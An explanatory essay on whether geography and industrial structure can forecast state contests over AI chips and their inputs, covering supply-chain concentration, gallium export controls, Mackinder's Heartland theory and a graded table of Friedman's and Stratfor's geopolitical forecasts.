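# Forecasting state competition over AI compute chokepoints from geography and industrial structure

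## What is being forecast, and how an AI chip is made

AI compute means the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, and the data centres that house them. Governments now compete over it, largely through export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods or services to certain countries or firms, or require a licence for it. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. China produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, and began requiring licences to export it in 2023.

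Some analysts hold that contests over AI compute can be seen coming, because the straits, ore deposits and factory clusters behind them change so slowly. If they are right, someone in 2021, for example, with a map of the world and a list of the factories that make AI chips and their ingredients could have said where states would contest AI compute, without knowing who governed which country or what they intended.

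### How much a map can settle

Geopolitical determinism is the view that geography and other impersonal forces leave leaders so little choice that an outsider can forecast how their states will behave. Its supporters differ widely in how much they claim.

The most extreme view is that geographic conditions dictate a country's history. The French philosopher Victor Cousin promised to tell from a country's physical map what part it would play in history, "not by accident, but of necessity; not at one epoch ...". Spate's encyclopedia article *Environmentalism* treats this as roughly the peak of the doctrine, in the mid-nineteenth century. Romer (2022) remarks in *Determinizm i posybilizm geograficzny w geopolityce* that researchers now take it for granted that geography does not decide everything, but some commentators still do not. George Friedman, who founded the forecasting company Stratfor,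 is a modern writer in the determinist tradition.

A more modest determinist claims only that conditions narrow the options. In Spate's example, two hundred frost-free nights a year allow a farmer to grow cotton but do not force anyone to, while a shorter season makes it harder. Similarly, a state with no lithography industry cannot withhold lithography machines from a rival, and a state that has one may or may not do so.

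The mildest claim is that conditions shift the odds. Spate preferred this view, and accepted the blame for its clumsy name, probabilism.

The opposing doctrine is possibilism, which began with the French geographer Paul Vidal de la Blache around 1900 and holds that a place offers possibilities and people choose among them. Lucien Febvre, one of its defenders, wrote, "There are nowhere necessities, but everywhere possibilities." Spate replied that the earth spreads those possibilities very unevenly. A determined person can do almost anything anywhere by paying enough, but having to pay is itself a constraint that the place imposes. This reply applies quite well to chips. No law of nature stops a government from building a complete chip industry at home, but the cost and the years required would differ enormously between countries, and a forecaster can try to estimate both.

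The political scientists Harold and Margaret Sprout, whose classification Spate reports, added what they called cognitive behaviourism, the view that leaders respond to their surroundings as they perceive them. A government that has not noticed its hold over some obscure material will not use that hold, even if a list of factories would show it.

Even the classical geopolitical writers were less deterministic than their reputation suggests. Nicholas Spykman, who led Yale's Institute of International Studies, called geography the most permanent factor in foreign policy. But according to *Rethinking Geopolitics*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, he also held that a location's value changes with transport routes, military technology and the centres of world power. The value of controlling a strait, for example, depends on what ships carry through it.

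### From design to data centre

Engineers first design an AI chip, laying out its billions of transistors with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what the chip should do into patterns that a factory can print. Most EDA software comes from Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned. Nvidia, a California company, is the dominant designer of AI processors and has no chip factories of its own.

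The next step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. American and then Japanese firms led the lithography industry before ASML did.

Lithography is one stage of fabrication. During fabrication, a factory (a "fab") prints, etches and deposits layer upon layer until the transistors and their wiring are complete. Nvidia and most other AI chip designers outsource fabrication to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The leading foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan.

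A processor also needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the processor. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make all of it.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one tightly connected unit. TSMC also dominates this step, with a process called CoWoS, so a designer who has found another foundry may still need TSMC to finish the chip.

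Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration at each of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, multiplied by 10,000. TSMC's 90 per cent share of advanced packaging contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × 10,000, or 8,100. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure.

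| Step | Leaders | Combined share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (Germany) | 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| AI processors | Nvidia (US) | about 86% | not available | – |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Most advanced fabrication | factories in Taiwan | 92% (older figure) | not available | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
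| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Cloud data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |

These are 2025 market figures, except for the Taiwanese fabrication share, which comes from a study of 2021 and is better read as a starting point than as a current measurement. Akimitsu gives the shares for software, processors, memory and cloud without saying which firms hold them, so for these the table names the 2025 market leaders. The suppliers' own suppliers are also concentrated, with five firms selling 90 per cent of silicon wafers and another five selling 70 per cent of fab equipment.

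The finished units go into data centres, which may be operated by companies from another country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry estimate that the United States holds about 54 per cent of the world's compute capacity. It also examines 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, running or planned, compiled from public sources up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operate 18 per cent of these projects, but their share by investment value is 48 per cent, and 56 per cent among projects with reported AI uses. These value-based shares are only a rough estimate of American companies' share of computing power, because investment value is a proxy, public sources on Chinese projects are thin, and no operator could be identified for 36 per cent of the total value.

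Still, the legal point does not depend on the exact percentage. International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad. An American-run data centre in Chile, which a map would count as Chilean, is therefore subject to claims by both governments. Which claim prevails depends on enforcement power and the company's cooperation.

A chokepoint is a place or production step that few parties control and that others cannot quickly replace. A high index shows only that few parties control a step, so it does not by itself make the step a chokepoint. How quickly others can replace the step depends on substitution, which means switching from a blocked input to another source, material or method. Cloud services and EUV machines differ in both concentration and ease of substitution. A customer who loses one cloud provider can move to another,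 at some cost, while a fab that loses access to ASML has no other supplier of EUV machines.

Akimitsu also argues that when an input makes up a tiny share of a product's cost, a state that controls it gets far more leverage from refusing to sell it than from raising its price. If the input's share of the cost is θ, a 1 per cent rise in its price raises the product's cost by about θ per cent. Suppose gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip (an invented number, but the true share is negligible). Doubling the price of gallium would then make the chip only 0.1 per cent more expensive, but running out of gallium would stop production. A state that holds such an input therefore uses export licences to restrict sales.

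### Three kinds of fixed condition

A fixed condition is a feature of the world that a forecaster assumes will not change before the date being forecast. Whether something counts as fixed depends on that date. For example, Taiwan's fabs are a fixed condition for a forecast about next year, but perhaps not for one about 2045.

Physical geography, such as straits, mountain ranges and the distance between an island and its neighbour, is the most stable kind. Sako (2026), in *Importance of geopolitics in AI development*, observes that AI, being digital, has little direct connection to physical geography. The two are connected through tangible things such as chips, minerals and electricity. Sako also describes a shift from traditional geopolitics, in which land and sea shape policy, towards geoeconomics, in which governments use tariffs, export controls and their hold over strategic assets to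 get political results.

Mineral deposits are usually measured by their reserves, the part that a company can extract profitably at current prices with current technology. Reserves can therefore change even when the deposits don't. When a supplier restricts exports and the price rises, estimated reserves elsewhere grow without anyone finding new ore. Output grows much later. A new mine takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first production, and construction alone takes four to five years even when the deposit is already known.

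The third kind is industrial positions, which firms and governments created. ASML's monopoly is one, and so are many positions that appear to be geological. China has 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of cobalt worldwide. It has about a third of graphite reserves but processes 93 per cent of graphite. For every mineral with reported reserves, Akimitsu found that concentration was lowest in the ground, higher at the mine and, where there was a figure, highest at the refinery. Cobalt ore comes closest to true geological concentration, with half of it in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

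China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium. This position depends on industry rather than deposits, though an analyst could easily misclassify it. Gallium has no ore of its own. It occurs as a trace in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and producers recover it while refining bauxite into alumina. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all used to produce gallium, and each stopped when cheaper Chinese material appeared. An analyst who attributed China's position to its deposits would have expected it to last indefinitely, and would have had no reason to ask what it costs to add a recovery circuit to an existing plant.

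### The parts of a forecast

A usable forecast specifies where the contest will happen, when, what instrument a state will use, and who will win. The place may be a step in production as well as a geographic location. "States will clash over chips" specifies none of these and is too vague to be wrong. An analyst can predict one of the four well and the others badly.

In 2020, a forecaster could have identified China as the place from a list of gallium producers, and the argument about cost shares would have suggested a refusal to sell as the instrument. The forecaster could not have used the list to predict the dates. China introduced export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. The price outside China rose sharply, which shows that buyers paid for the restriction but not that China got what it wanted from them. Spate saw a similar split in traditional political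 geography, where terrain may fix the general zone of a frontier while historical accident decides exactly where the line runs.

Each row of the table above could lead to a conflict, so an analyst who names them all will be right about some and deserve little credit for it. A forecast therefore also needs a base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable past cases. Here, the base rate would be the share of concentrated inputs that a state has cut off in a typical year, out of all those that some state could have cut off.

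Forecasts stated as probabilities can be graded with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. An 80 per cent forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 without knowing anything about the subject, so knowledge of geography and industrial structure ought to help a forecaster score below that.

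The eight cases below run from the British geographer Halford Mackinder's 1904 forecast, based on the railways of Eurasia, to the export controls of 2026. Each case covers which condition the forecaster or government treated as fixed, what they forecast from it, what happened, and whether the condition lasted.

### Will the concentration last?

Analysts of AI chips divide into two camps on the fourth question. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that the concentration of the chip supply chain, which took decades and trillions of dollars to build, is unlikely to change for the foreseeable future. Many steps have one to three companies, whereas each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states restrict trade in nuclear equipment, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The important chip companies are in the United States,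 Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which Belfield counts as allies. Several of these companies earn monopoly-sized margins although others have tried to compete, which suggests that the barriers to entry are very high.

That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks for forecasting what states will do, because it mostly concerns companies that gave up when they could not make money. A government that has lost its chip supply may be willing to lose money for twenty years. Belfield also has a stake in the answer, since the paper proposes international agreements that reward compliance with access to chips, and these would be weaker if states could get chips elsewhere.

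The other camp expects rivals to get around the chokepoints. Belfield lists the ways they might do so: smuggling, algorithms that need less compute, and a supply chain of their own. The judgement in 2024 was that smuggling remained small and that a domestic supply chain was "years if not decades away". Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, takes a position between the two camps. Smaller models, openly released models and lower running costs make entry easier, but working at scale still requires advanced chips.

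Akimitsu's mineral examples support both sides of the argument. When people have built a dominant position, others can build a rival one, and sometimes buyers find a substitute. Battery makers cut their exposure to cobalt by switching to a cobalt-free chemistry, which grew from about 10 per cent of the electric-vehicle battery market in 2020 to more than 55 per cent in 2025. But substitution does not always happen. Industry lore held that manufacturers would switch from copper to aluminium once copper cost three times as much, yet the ratio has been above three and a half for most of the past five years and they have not switched. Manufacturers tend to use less of a material instead, and rare-earth use per unit is nearly 30 per cent below its 2010 level. New refineries are slow to appear because a private investor needs a secure supply of ore and committed buyers, and must expect the dominant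 producer to cut prices until the newcomer fails. How far this applies to EUV machines is uncertain. A lithography system is much harder to copy than a refinery, and chip designers have no ready substitute like the cobalt-free battery.

The disagreement hardly matters for a forecast about the next two years, since both camps expect ASML and TSMC to hold their positions that long. It does matter for 2035, and Belfield's "years if not decades" is too vague to use for that date. A 2035 forecast that treats today's chip industry as fixed is safe if those positions last decades, but will fail before 2035 if they last only years.

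## Mackinder's 1904 forecast from the map of Eurasia

On 25 January 1904 Halford Mackinder, the new director of the London School of Economics, told the Royal Geographical Society that four centuries of European sea power were coming to an end. He argued that railways would soon give the advantage to whichever state held the interior of Asia, and that state was Russia. This would threaten the British Empire, which depended on its navy. *The Geographical Pivot of History* (Mackinder, 1904) also contains forecasts specific enough to check, as does the work of George Friedman and other writers who forecast from maps a century later.

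### Horse, ship and railway

Mackinder began with the premise that explorers and colonists had run out of unclaimed land. He argued that states could now expand only at one another's expense, so a crisis in one region would do damage everywhere, just as a shell does more harm inside a building than in an earthwork.

Mackinder then picked out a region in the centre and north of Europe and Asia, covering some 9 million of their 21 million square miles, that ships could not enter by river from the ocean. The Volga and the two great rivers of Central Asia empty into salt lakes, and the Ob, Yenisei and Lena empty into the frozen Arctic. He called this region the pivot, and later the Heartland. Around it he drew an inner crescent of lands open to both armies and ships, including Germany, Turkey, India and China, and an outer crescent of overseas powers such as Britain, Japan and the United States.

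Mackinder argued that the pivot's importance had risen and fallen with the means of transport. For a thousand years, horsemen such as the Huns, Magyars and Mongols rode across the 4,000 miles of grassland between Hungary and Manchuria and into the settled countries at its edges. Their power stopped where the forests and mountains began. Then European sailors found the route round Africa to the Indies, which let ships reach every coast of Asia from behind and gave Europe access to more than thirty times as much sea and coastland as before.

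The American naval officer Alfred Mahan had built a general theory on this advantage. According to *Rethinking Geopolitics*, he argued that sea powers would keep winning because water transport is cheaper than land transport and because continental states exhaust themselves defending their borders. Steamships and the Suez Canal at first seemed to support his theory, since early railways mostly carried goods to ports. Mackinder thought transcontinental railways would reverse this. He expected them to matter most in the steppe, where there was little stone or timber for roads and trains replaced horses and camels directly.

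### Four handlings against two

Mackinder accepted that ocean freight was cheap, but noted that seaborne goods had to be loaded or unloaded four times: at the factory, the export wharf, the import wharf and the inland warehouse. Goods sent by rail could go straight from the factory to the warehouse, with only two handlings. Seaborne goods would therefore compete only up to a certain distance inland.

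His rule is easy to write down. Let h be the cost of one handling, S the cost of the voyage and r the cost of moving the goods one mile by rail. A customer lives d miles from the nearest port and L miles by direct rail from the factory. The sea route costs 4h + S + rd and the rail route costs 2h + rL, so the sea route is cheaper when

2h + S < r(L − d).

The sea route is cheaper when two extra handlings plus the voyage cost less than the rail miles that the ship saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one handling costs as much as 300 miles of rail and the voyage as much as 900. The sea route is then cheaper wherever it saves more than 1,500 miles of track. In Mackinder's own example, English coal arriving by sea and German coal arriving by rail reportedly competed on these terms midway through Lombardy.

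Mackinder trusted geography because its quantities were "more measurable and more nearly constant than the human", but he was not a strict determinist. "Man and not nature initiates," he wrote, "but nature in large measure controls." He also conceded that the balance of power depended on the "relative number, virility, equipment, and organization of the competing peoples". This is a large concession, because a forecaster who knows the rivers and plains must still estimate all four.

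### The forecasts against the record

The Russo-Japanese War began to test Mackinder's argument within a fortnight. The historical geographer Robin Butlin recounts that the Japanese navy attacked Port Arthur, Russia's harbour in Manchuria, and that the city surrendered the following January. Mackinder had just cited the Russian army in Manchuria as evidence of the new mobility of land power. The Trans-Siberian Railway delivered some 300,000 men to the far end of Asia, but Japan, an island state of the outer crescent, won the war. Mackinder had, however, described the line as "single and precarious".

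Mackinder wrote that the century would "not be old" before railways covered all Asia. Railways did spread, but more slowly than he predicted. The line joining Turkestan to Siberia opened in 1930, and no railway reached Lhasa until 2006. Afghanistan still has little more than short spurs from its neighbours' networks. China now has more than 160,000 kilometres of track and India nearly 70,000, but both networks are densest in the populous lands near the coast. The pivot itself has a few long trunk lines.

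Mackinder made a bolder claim based on the railways. He thought it "inevitable" that a vast economic world, more or less apart and "inaccessible to oceanic commerce", would develop inside Russia and Mongolia. Something like it existed for much of the twentieth century, when the Soviet Union built heavy industry in the Urals and Siberia and traded little with the maritime countries. But the state monopoly on foreign trade, which the Soviet government established in 1918, isolated the country more than distance from a port did. When the government wanted American grain in 1972, it was able to bring it in by ship. Since the Soviet collapse, Russia has exported much of its oil by tanker, and Kazakhstan, deep inside the pivot, has sent most of its oil by pipeline to a port on the Black Sea.

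Mackinder was right that rail would open up the Eurasian interior, but the interior did not become a rival to the ocean economy. Ships carry more than 80 per cent of world merchandise trade by volume, or roughly 12 billion tonnes a year, on the usual United Nations estimate. Freight trains between China and Europe, the nearest modern equivalent of what Mackinder imagined, carried about two million standard containers in 2024, many of them only as far as Russia. Ships carried more than twenty million between Asia and Europe. Railways do dominate inside Russia, where ships cannot compete, and they move more than four-fifths of the freight that does not go by pipeline.

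Mackinder was more tentative about alliances. If Germany "were to ally herself with Russia", he warned, the two might use the continent's resources to build a fleet, and "the empire of the world would then be in sight". Hitler and Stalin formed such an alliance with their pact of August 1939, and it lasted 22 months. Germany received Soviet oil and grain, but no great fleet followed. Hitler then invaded the Soviet Union, although the geography of Eurasia had not changed since the signing.

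He also named five places, France, Italy, Egypt, India and Korea, where overseas navies would land and supply armies to tie down the continental allies. British and American forces did fight in Egypt, Italy and France between 1940 and 1944, and in Korea from 1950. But a forecaster who names five large countries on the edge of Eurasia will probably be right about several of them over half a century. Mackinder was also wrong about the coalition, since Russia was on the side of the overseas powers for most of the fighting in Egypt, Italy and France.

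Black (2025), in *Geopolitics*, gives a similar example from January 1943, when *Fortune* magazine predicted, because of the Alps and the Pyrenees, that the Allies would not invade Germany in force from North Africa. They never did, but they landed in Italy that year and in southern France in 1944. The magazine also cautioned that modern war involves too many other variables for geography alone to determine where the fighting will be.

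In 1904, Mackinder cited the sale of Alaska as evidence of a "law of policy" that Russia should hold no overseas territory, just as Britain should dominate the ocean. British dominance lasted another 18 years, until Britain accepted parity with the American battle fleet in 1922. The claim about Russia has held literally, since it has acquired no overseas colonies since then. But the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and used naval bases in Syria and Vietnam, and from 1957 its rockets could reach the outer crescent, which Mackinder had described as inaccessible to the land power of Eurasia.

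Two of Mackinder's smaller forecasts did well. The United States built the Panama Canal, as he said it would, though it had signed the treaty for it two months before he spoke. He also doubted that any social revolution would change Russia's relation to its geographical limits, and the Bolsheviks went on to rule most of the tsars' territory and compete with the same maritime powers. That held until 1991, when Central Asia and Ukraine became independent and the pivot no longer belonged to one state.

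Mackinder's confidence did not match his accuracy. He said a German-Russian alliance "might" happen, and it did. He called a separate inland economy "inevitable", but it lasted only as long as a government enforced it. If "inevitable" means a 99 per cent chance that this economy would still exist a century later, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1.

### Amery's reply

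Leo Amery, a journalist who later became a cabinet minister, offered a competing forecast in the discussion after the lecture. He agreed that sea power was too weak without a large industry and population behind it. But he expected aircraft to supplement both ships and trains, and then "the successful powers will be those who have the greatest industrial basis", whether they were in the middle of a continent or on an island. The Wright brothers had made their first powered flight less than six weeks earlier. Mackinder had mentioned flight only in passing, when he called ships the widest possible mobility "short of a winged mobility".

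Amery's rule would have served a forecaster better than Mackinder's map. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that by 1900 the United States produced nearly a quarter of the world's manufactures and Russia less than a tenth, so anyone who applied the rule would have picked the United States as the coming power. In 1944 American factories built about 96,000 aircraft, more than Germany and Japan together, and a year later American scientists had produced an atomic bomb. *Notes on the War News*, a New Zealand newspaper column from January 1943, made much the same case against Mackinder, placing the world's centre of power in North America because of its ingenuity and dismissing acreage as a misleading measure.

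The New York Review of Books (2004) concluded that "Amery was right". At the time, the United States had about 130,000 troops in Iraq and 15,000 in Afghanistan, and was using bases in Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan, inside Mackinder's pivot. Its industry and science had allowed it to go anywhere. But Uzbekistan evicted the Americans in 2005, and in 2021 the Taliban retook Afghanistan as the last American troops were leaving. Amery had claimed that the leading industrial power could "defeat all others", and Afghanistan, like Vietnam before it, is a clear counterexample. His rule predicts which states will be able to fight far from home, but is much worse at predicting whether they will achieve their aims.

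Amery's rule also makes forecasting harder, because industry moves and rivers do not. The United States led the world in manufacturing for about a century, and China now produces close to 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing output. A forecaster using the rule from 1904 onward would have needed new production figures every decade or so to keep it accurate.

### What Mackinder changed in 1919 and 1943

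After the First World War, Mackinder expanded the lecture into a book, *Democratic Ideals and Reality* (Mackinder, 1919). The preface presents it as an elaboration of his 1904 ideas, but he had shifted his emphasis west. Germany had nearly conquered eastern Europe, and he now treated that region as the way into the Heartland. His dictum was that whoever rules East Europe commands the Heartland, whoever rules the Heartland commands the "World-Island" of Europe, Asia and Africa, and whoever rules the World-Island commands the world.

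He also enlarged the Heartland to include the basins of the Baltic and Black Seas. Ships can enter both, but he reasoned that a strong land power could now close them. This changed the definition of the region from the area ships could not reach to the area from which an army could exclude them, so its boundaries now depended on weapons as much as on rivers.

Mackinder proposed a belt of independent states from the Baltic to the Adriatic, with British and American support, to keep Germany and Russia apart. *Mackinder's World* (Sempa, 2000), a sympathetic account, emphasises how well his warning stood up. The states were created but received little of the outside support he had called for, and the Second World War began in Poland in 1939, when Germany and the Soviet Union divided the country between them.

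The dictum was a much worse forecast than the warning. From 1945 to 1989 the Soviet Union dominated eastern Europe and held nearly all the Heartland, so Mackinder's conditions were met about as fully as they are ever likely to be. But it did not command western Europe, the Middle East, India or Africa, and after 1960 it could not even command China, its largest ally.

According to Sempa, Mackinder's ideas had little influence in Britain or America between the wars. In Munich, however, the geographer Karl Haushofer admired the 1904 paper and recommended a bloc of Germany, Russia and Japan, close to the combination Mackinder had feared. How much Haushofer influenced Hitler is unclear, and Black thinks historians have exaggerated it. Still, anyone who publishes a forecast about states should expect some of their governments to read it, and a forecast that warns one government can give another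 a plan.

In 1943, Mackinder revised the theory again in *Foreign Affairs*. He cut the Heartland back to the Soviet Union west of the Yenisei and called it "the greatest natural fortress on earth". He gave almost equal weight to the "Midland Ocean", his term for the North Atlantic together with eastern North America, Britain and France. That grouping closely resembles NATO, founded six years later. He also hoped that Russia would work with these countries to restrain Germany after the war, but that hope failed within a few years.

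Sempa holds that Mackinder's analysis has held up over time, while Black writes of his "alleged prescience" and considers him a secondary figure. They are partly arguing about different things, since Black mainly objects that Mackinder had little influence on policymakers. The boundary changes matter more for judging Mackinder's accuracy. A forecaster who redraws the decisive region after each major war is fitting the map to events, and can hardly claim later that the map predicted them.

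### Spykman's opposite conclusion

During the Second World War, Nicholas Spykman concluded that the edge of Eurasia mattered more than the middle. He called the edge the rimland, which corresponds roughly to Mackinder's inner crescent. He answered Mackinder's dictum with his own, which begins "Who controls the rimland rules Eurasia". Spykman died in 1943 and colleagues completed *The Geography of the Peace*, the book that contains the argument, so scholars still debate how much of the concept is his.

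Spykman started from population and industry. The interior was thinly populated, and ice, mountains and deserts made it hard to move large forces out of it. The rim had most of the population and industry, and its states could use both land and sea. Mackinder himself had written in 1904 that the coastal regions of Europe, India and China held two-thirds of the world's people on less than 7 million square miles. He was describing what the pivot power might one day conquer, but Spykman thought the same concentration of people would make the rim states powerful in the first place.

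Spykman also denied that history was a contest between land power and sea power. Britain and Russia had fought on the same side against Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler, each of whom was trying to dominate the rim. According to Classics of Strategy, a website on strategic thinkers, he therefore advised that the United States must prevent any hostile power or coalition from dominating the Old World, because an attacker could then use the ocean as a highway.

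The Cold War does little to distinguish the two theories. Its crises in Greece, Turkey, Iran and Korea took place where the Heartland power met the rim, so they fit both theories. Economic growth distinguishes the theories better. Russia, with most of the pivot's resources, produces roughly 2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, while the rim contains China, India, Japan, South Korea and western Europe. Spykman predicted in 1942 that a modernised China would become the strongest power in Asia and that the United States would have to protect Japan. Both predictions came true, although Japan was then at war with the United States and occupied much of China.

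Mackinder forecast in 1904 that if the Chinese, organised by Japan, conquered Russian territory, they would add an ocean frontage to the continent's resources. China has since become the world's largest shipbuilder without conquering Siberia, using iron ore shipped from Australia and Brazil, which fits Spykman's reasoning better. Spykman also made mistakes. He suggested that Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had a common interest in jointly policing the rim after the Second World War, but by 1949 the Western powers had formed an alliance against the Soviet Union.

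### What a fixed place is worth

Mackinder was right that geographical quantities are nearly constant. The Volga still flows into the Caspian, and ships still cannot reach most of the 9 million square miles he marked. The problem was with the other quantities his forecast needed.

Of the freight rule's five terms, only the two distances, L and d, depend on where places are, and even L depends on where someone has laid track. The costs of handling, of the voyage and of a mile of rail all depend on technology, and Mackinder had no reason to expect them to stay constant. In 1956 an American shipping company began to load sealed metal containers instead of loose cargo, and estimated that this cut the cost of loading a ton from nearly six dollars to about sixteen cents. The extra handlings became almost free, and avoiding them had been the railway's main advantage in his comparison. In the invented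 example above, if the cost of a handling falls from the equivalent of 300 miles of rail to 10, ships win wherever they save 920 miles of track instead of 1,500. Seaborne goods can then compete hundreds of miles further inland, although the map is unchanged.

Mackinder explained that transport had already changed the pivot's value twice, but he treated the railway as the last change that mattered. Trucks, aircraft, pipelines and long-range missiles followed within about fifty years, and each changed the value of holding the interior of a continent.

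Minerals can gain value in the same way. Gallium had no significant industrial use in 1904, so a strategist listing important materials would have left it out, although bauxite contained as much of it then as now. The semiconductor industry made it worth restricting. A forecast based on a fixed place or deposit therefore also depends on the technology that makes it valuable, and it holds only until one of them changes. In Mackinder's case the technology changed first, and he had not said when it would.

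## The published forecasts of George Friedman, Stratfor and Peter Zeihan

George Friedman and Peter Zeihan forecast from geography as Mackinder did, but they often attach deadlines, and several of these have passed. Friedman founded Stratfor in 1996 and left in 2015 to start another forecasting company, Geopolitical Futures. Zeihan worked for Stratfor until 2012 and now writes books and advises companies under his own name. Together they have made far more claims than Mackinder did in his lecture. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has measured how well other people forecast similar events.

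### Imperatives and constraints

Friedman (2019), in *George Friedman's Thoughts*, calls himself a determinist. He regards geography as a fundamental influence on human behaviour but not the only one, and cites Greek philosophy as an idea that shaped people far from where it began. He still links its spread to geography, because Greek ideas reached the rest of the world through European conquest.

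Friedman's argument starts with individuals. Someone born in a Mumbai slum is unlikely to become a partner in a private equity fund, and someone born in Highland Park, a rich suburb of Dallas, is unlikely to become a petty thief. There are exceptions, but a person's birthplace is usually enough to predict the rough course of their life. He then applies the same reasoning to nations. Americans share a place, and therefore share imperatives (things they must do) and constraints (things they cannot do), so an analyst can predict the direction their country will take.

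This method gives little weight to individual leaders. According to Geopolitical Futures' *About us* page, impersonal forces such as geography, population, scarce resources and military strength govern world leaders, and an analyst who knows what compels and constrains a leader can predict what the country will do. For example, in its *Decade Forecast* (2015), which covers the years to 2025, Stratfor held that the United States has an "almost automatic" imperative to stop any one power from dominating Europe, and concluded that the United States would build an alliance against Russia early. Stratfor expected constraints to keep China from being an aggressive military force, because geography made attacks by land difficult, if not impossible, and the Chinese navy lacked experience.

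Friedman's argument is weakest where it moves from individuals to nations. An insurer can predict how many of a million drivers will crash because the drivers' individual quirks mostly cancel out. But an invasion is a single decision by a few people, so there is no similar averaging. Friedman also compares forecasting to stepping off the kerb and trusting an approaching car to stop. But a pedestrian has seen thousands of cars stop, while forecasters have far fewer cases of a country like Russia running short of oil revenue.

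Leaders also seem to matter more than the method allows. Geopolitical Futures lists a reconciliation between the United States and Iran among its successes. The two countries agreed a nuclear deal in 2015 under Barack Obama, but Donald Trump left it in 2018, and American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Geography stayed the same and populations and resources changed little, so the change of president is the most obvious explanation.

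### Dated claims and their outcomes

In *The Coming War with Japan* (1991), Friedman and Meredith LeBard argued that the end of the Soviet threat would turn the United States and Japan into rivals over trade and the sea routes that bring Japan its oil. They expected the rivalry to end in war within about a generation.

Friedman's best-known book is *The Next 100 Years* (2009). According to Kirkus Reviews, it forecast that China would crash and fragment, that a reviving Russia would try to recover defensible borders and then collapse, and that Japan, Turkey and Poland would fill the gap. A review in The Express Tribune reports that Friedman expected China to be busy trying not to break up in 2020. The book also forecasts American wars with Japan, Turkey and Mexico, as The Week noted, but not until around the middle of the century or later.

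Zeihan's *The Accidental Superpower* (2014) starts from what he calls the balance of transport, the idea that a country does well if goods move easily inside it and armies cannot easily get in. He puts the cost of moving a container one mile at 17 cents by water and $2.40 by truck, and counts 14,650 miles of navigable rivers in the United States against about 2,000 each in China and Germany. He also considers the age of each population, because a country with many pensioners and few young workers consumes and invests less.

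From this he derives a forecast about trade. After 1944, in his account, the United States opened its market to its allies and protected their shipping, and in return they stood with it against the Soviet Union. Now that the Soviet Union is gone and the United States has its own food and energy, Zeihan expects the United States to stop maintaining the arrangement. Countries that depend on distant suppliers and customers would then suffer badly, and he expects both China and Europe to collapse. He described the book as being about the next fifteen years, so these forecasts run to 2029.

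Zeihan extended the argument to chips in *The End of the World Is Just the Beginning* (2022). He argued that advanced chips need suppliers in so many countries that the industry could not survive the loss of safe and open trade.

The table marks a claim as a hit or a miss if its deadline has passed and the outcome is clear. "Open" means the deadline is still ahead. "Too vague" means two honest readers could grade the claim differently given the same events.

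| Forecaster and year | Claim | What happened by October 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and LeBard, 1991 | The United States and Japan go to war within about a generation | They are still allies | Miss |
| Friedman, 2009 | Russia tries to regain its old borders, starting with Ukraine and Belarus | It annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded Ukraine in 2022 | Hit |
| Friedman, 2009 | China breaks up, or is struggling in 2020 not to | Beijing had more control in 2020 than in 2009 | Miss |
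| Friedman, 2009 | The United States fights Japan, Turkey and Mexico | Not due until mid-century or later | Open |
| Stratfor, 2010 | Chinese growth falls dramatically in the 2010s | It fell from over 10% in 2010 to about 6% in 2019 | Hit |
| Stratfor, 2010 | EU institutions survive under strain, and nationalism grows | Britain voted to leave in 2016, and the institutions survived | Hit |
| Stratfor, 2015 | Russia fragments by 2025 | No region broke away | Miss |
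| Stratfor, 2015 | The number of states in Europe grows | No new state won recognition | Miss |
| Stratfor, 2015 | Germany enters a long decline and then a political crisis | Output barely grew after 2019 and the government fell in 2024, but Germany is still the EU's largest economy | Partial hit |
| Stratfor, 2015 | Poland prospers and leads an alliance that dominates Belarus and Ukraine | Poland grew and rearmed, but Belarus moved closer to Russia | Partial hit |
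| Stratfor, 2015 | War south of its border draws Turkey in | Turkish troops entered Syria in 2016 | Hit |
| Stratfor, 2015 | China slows down and becomes more dictatorial | Growth slowed, and China abolished presidential term limits in 2018 | Hit |
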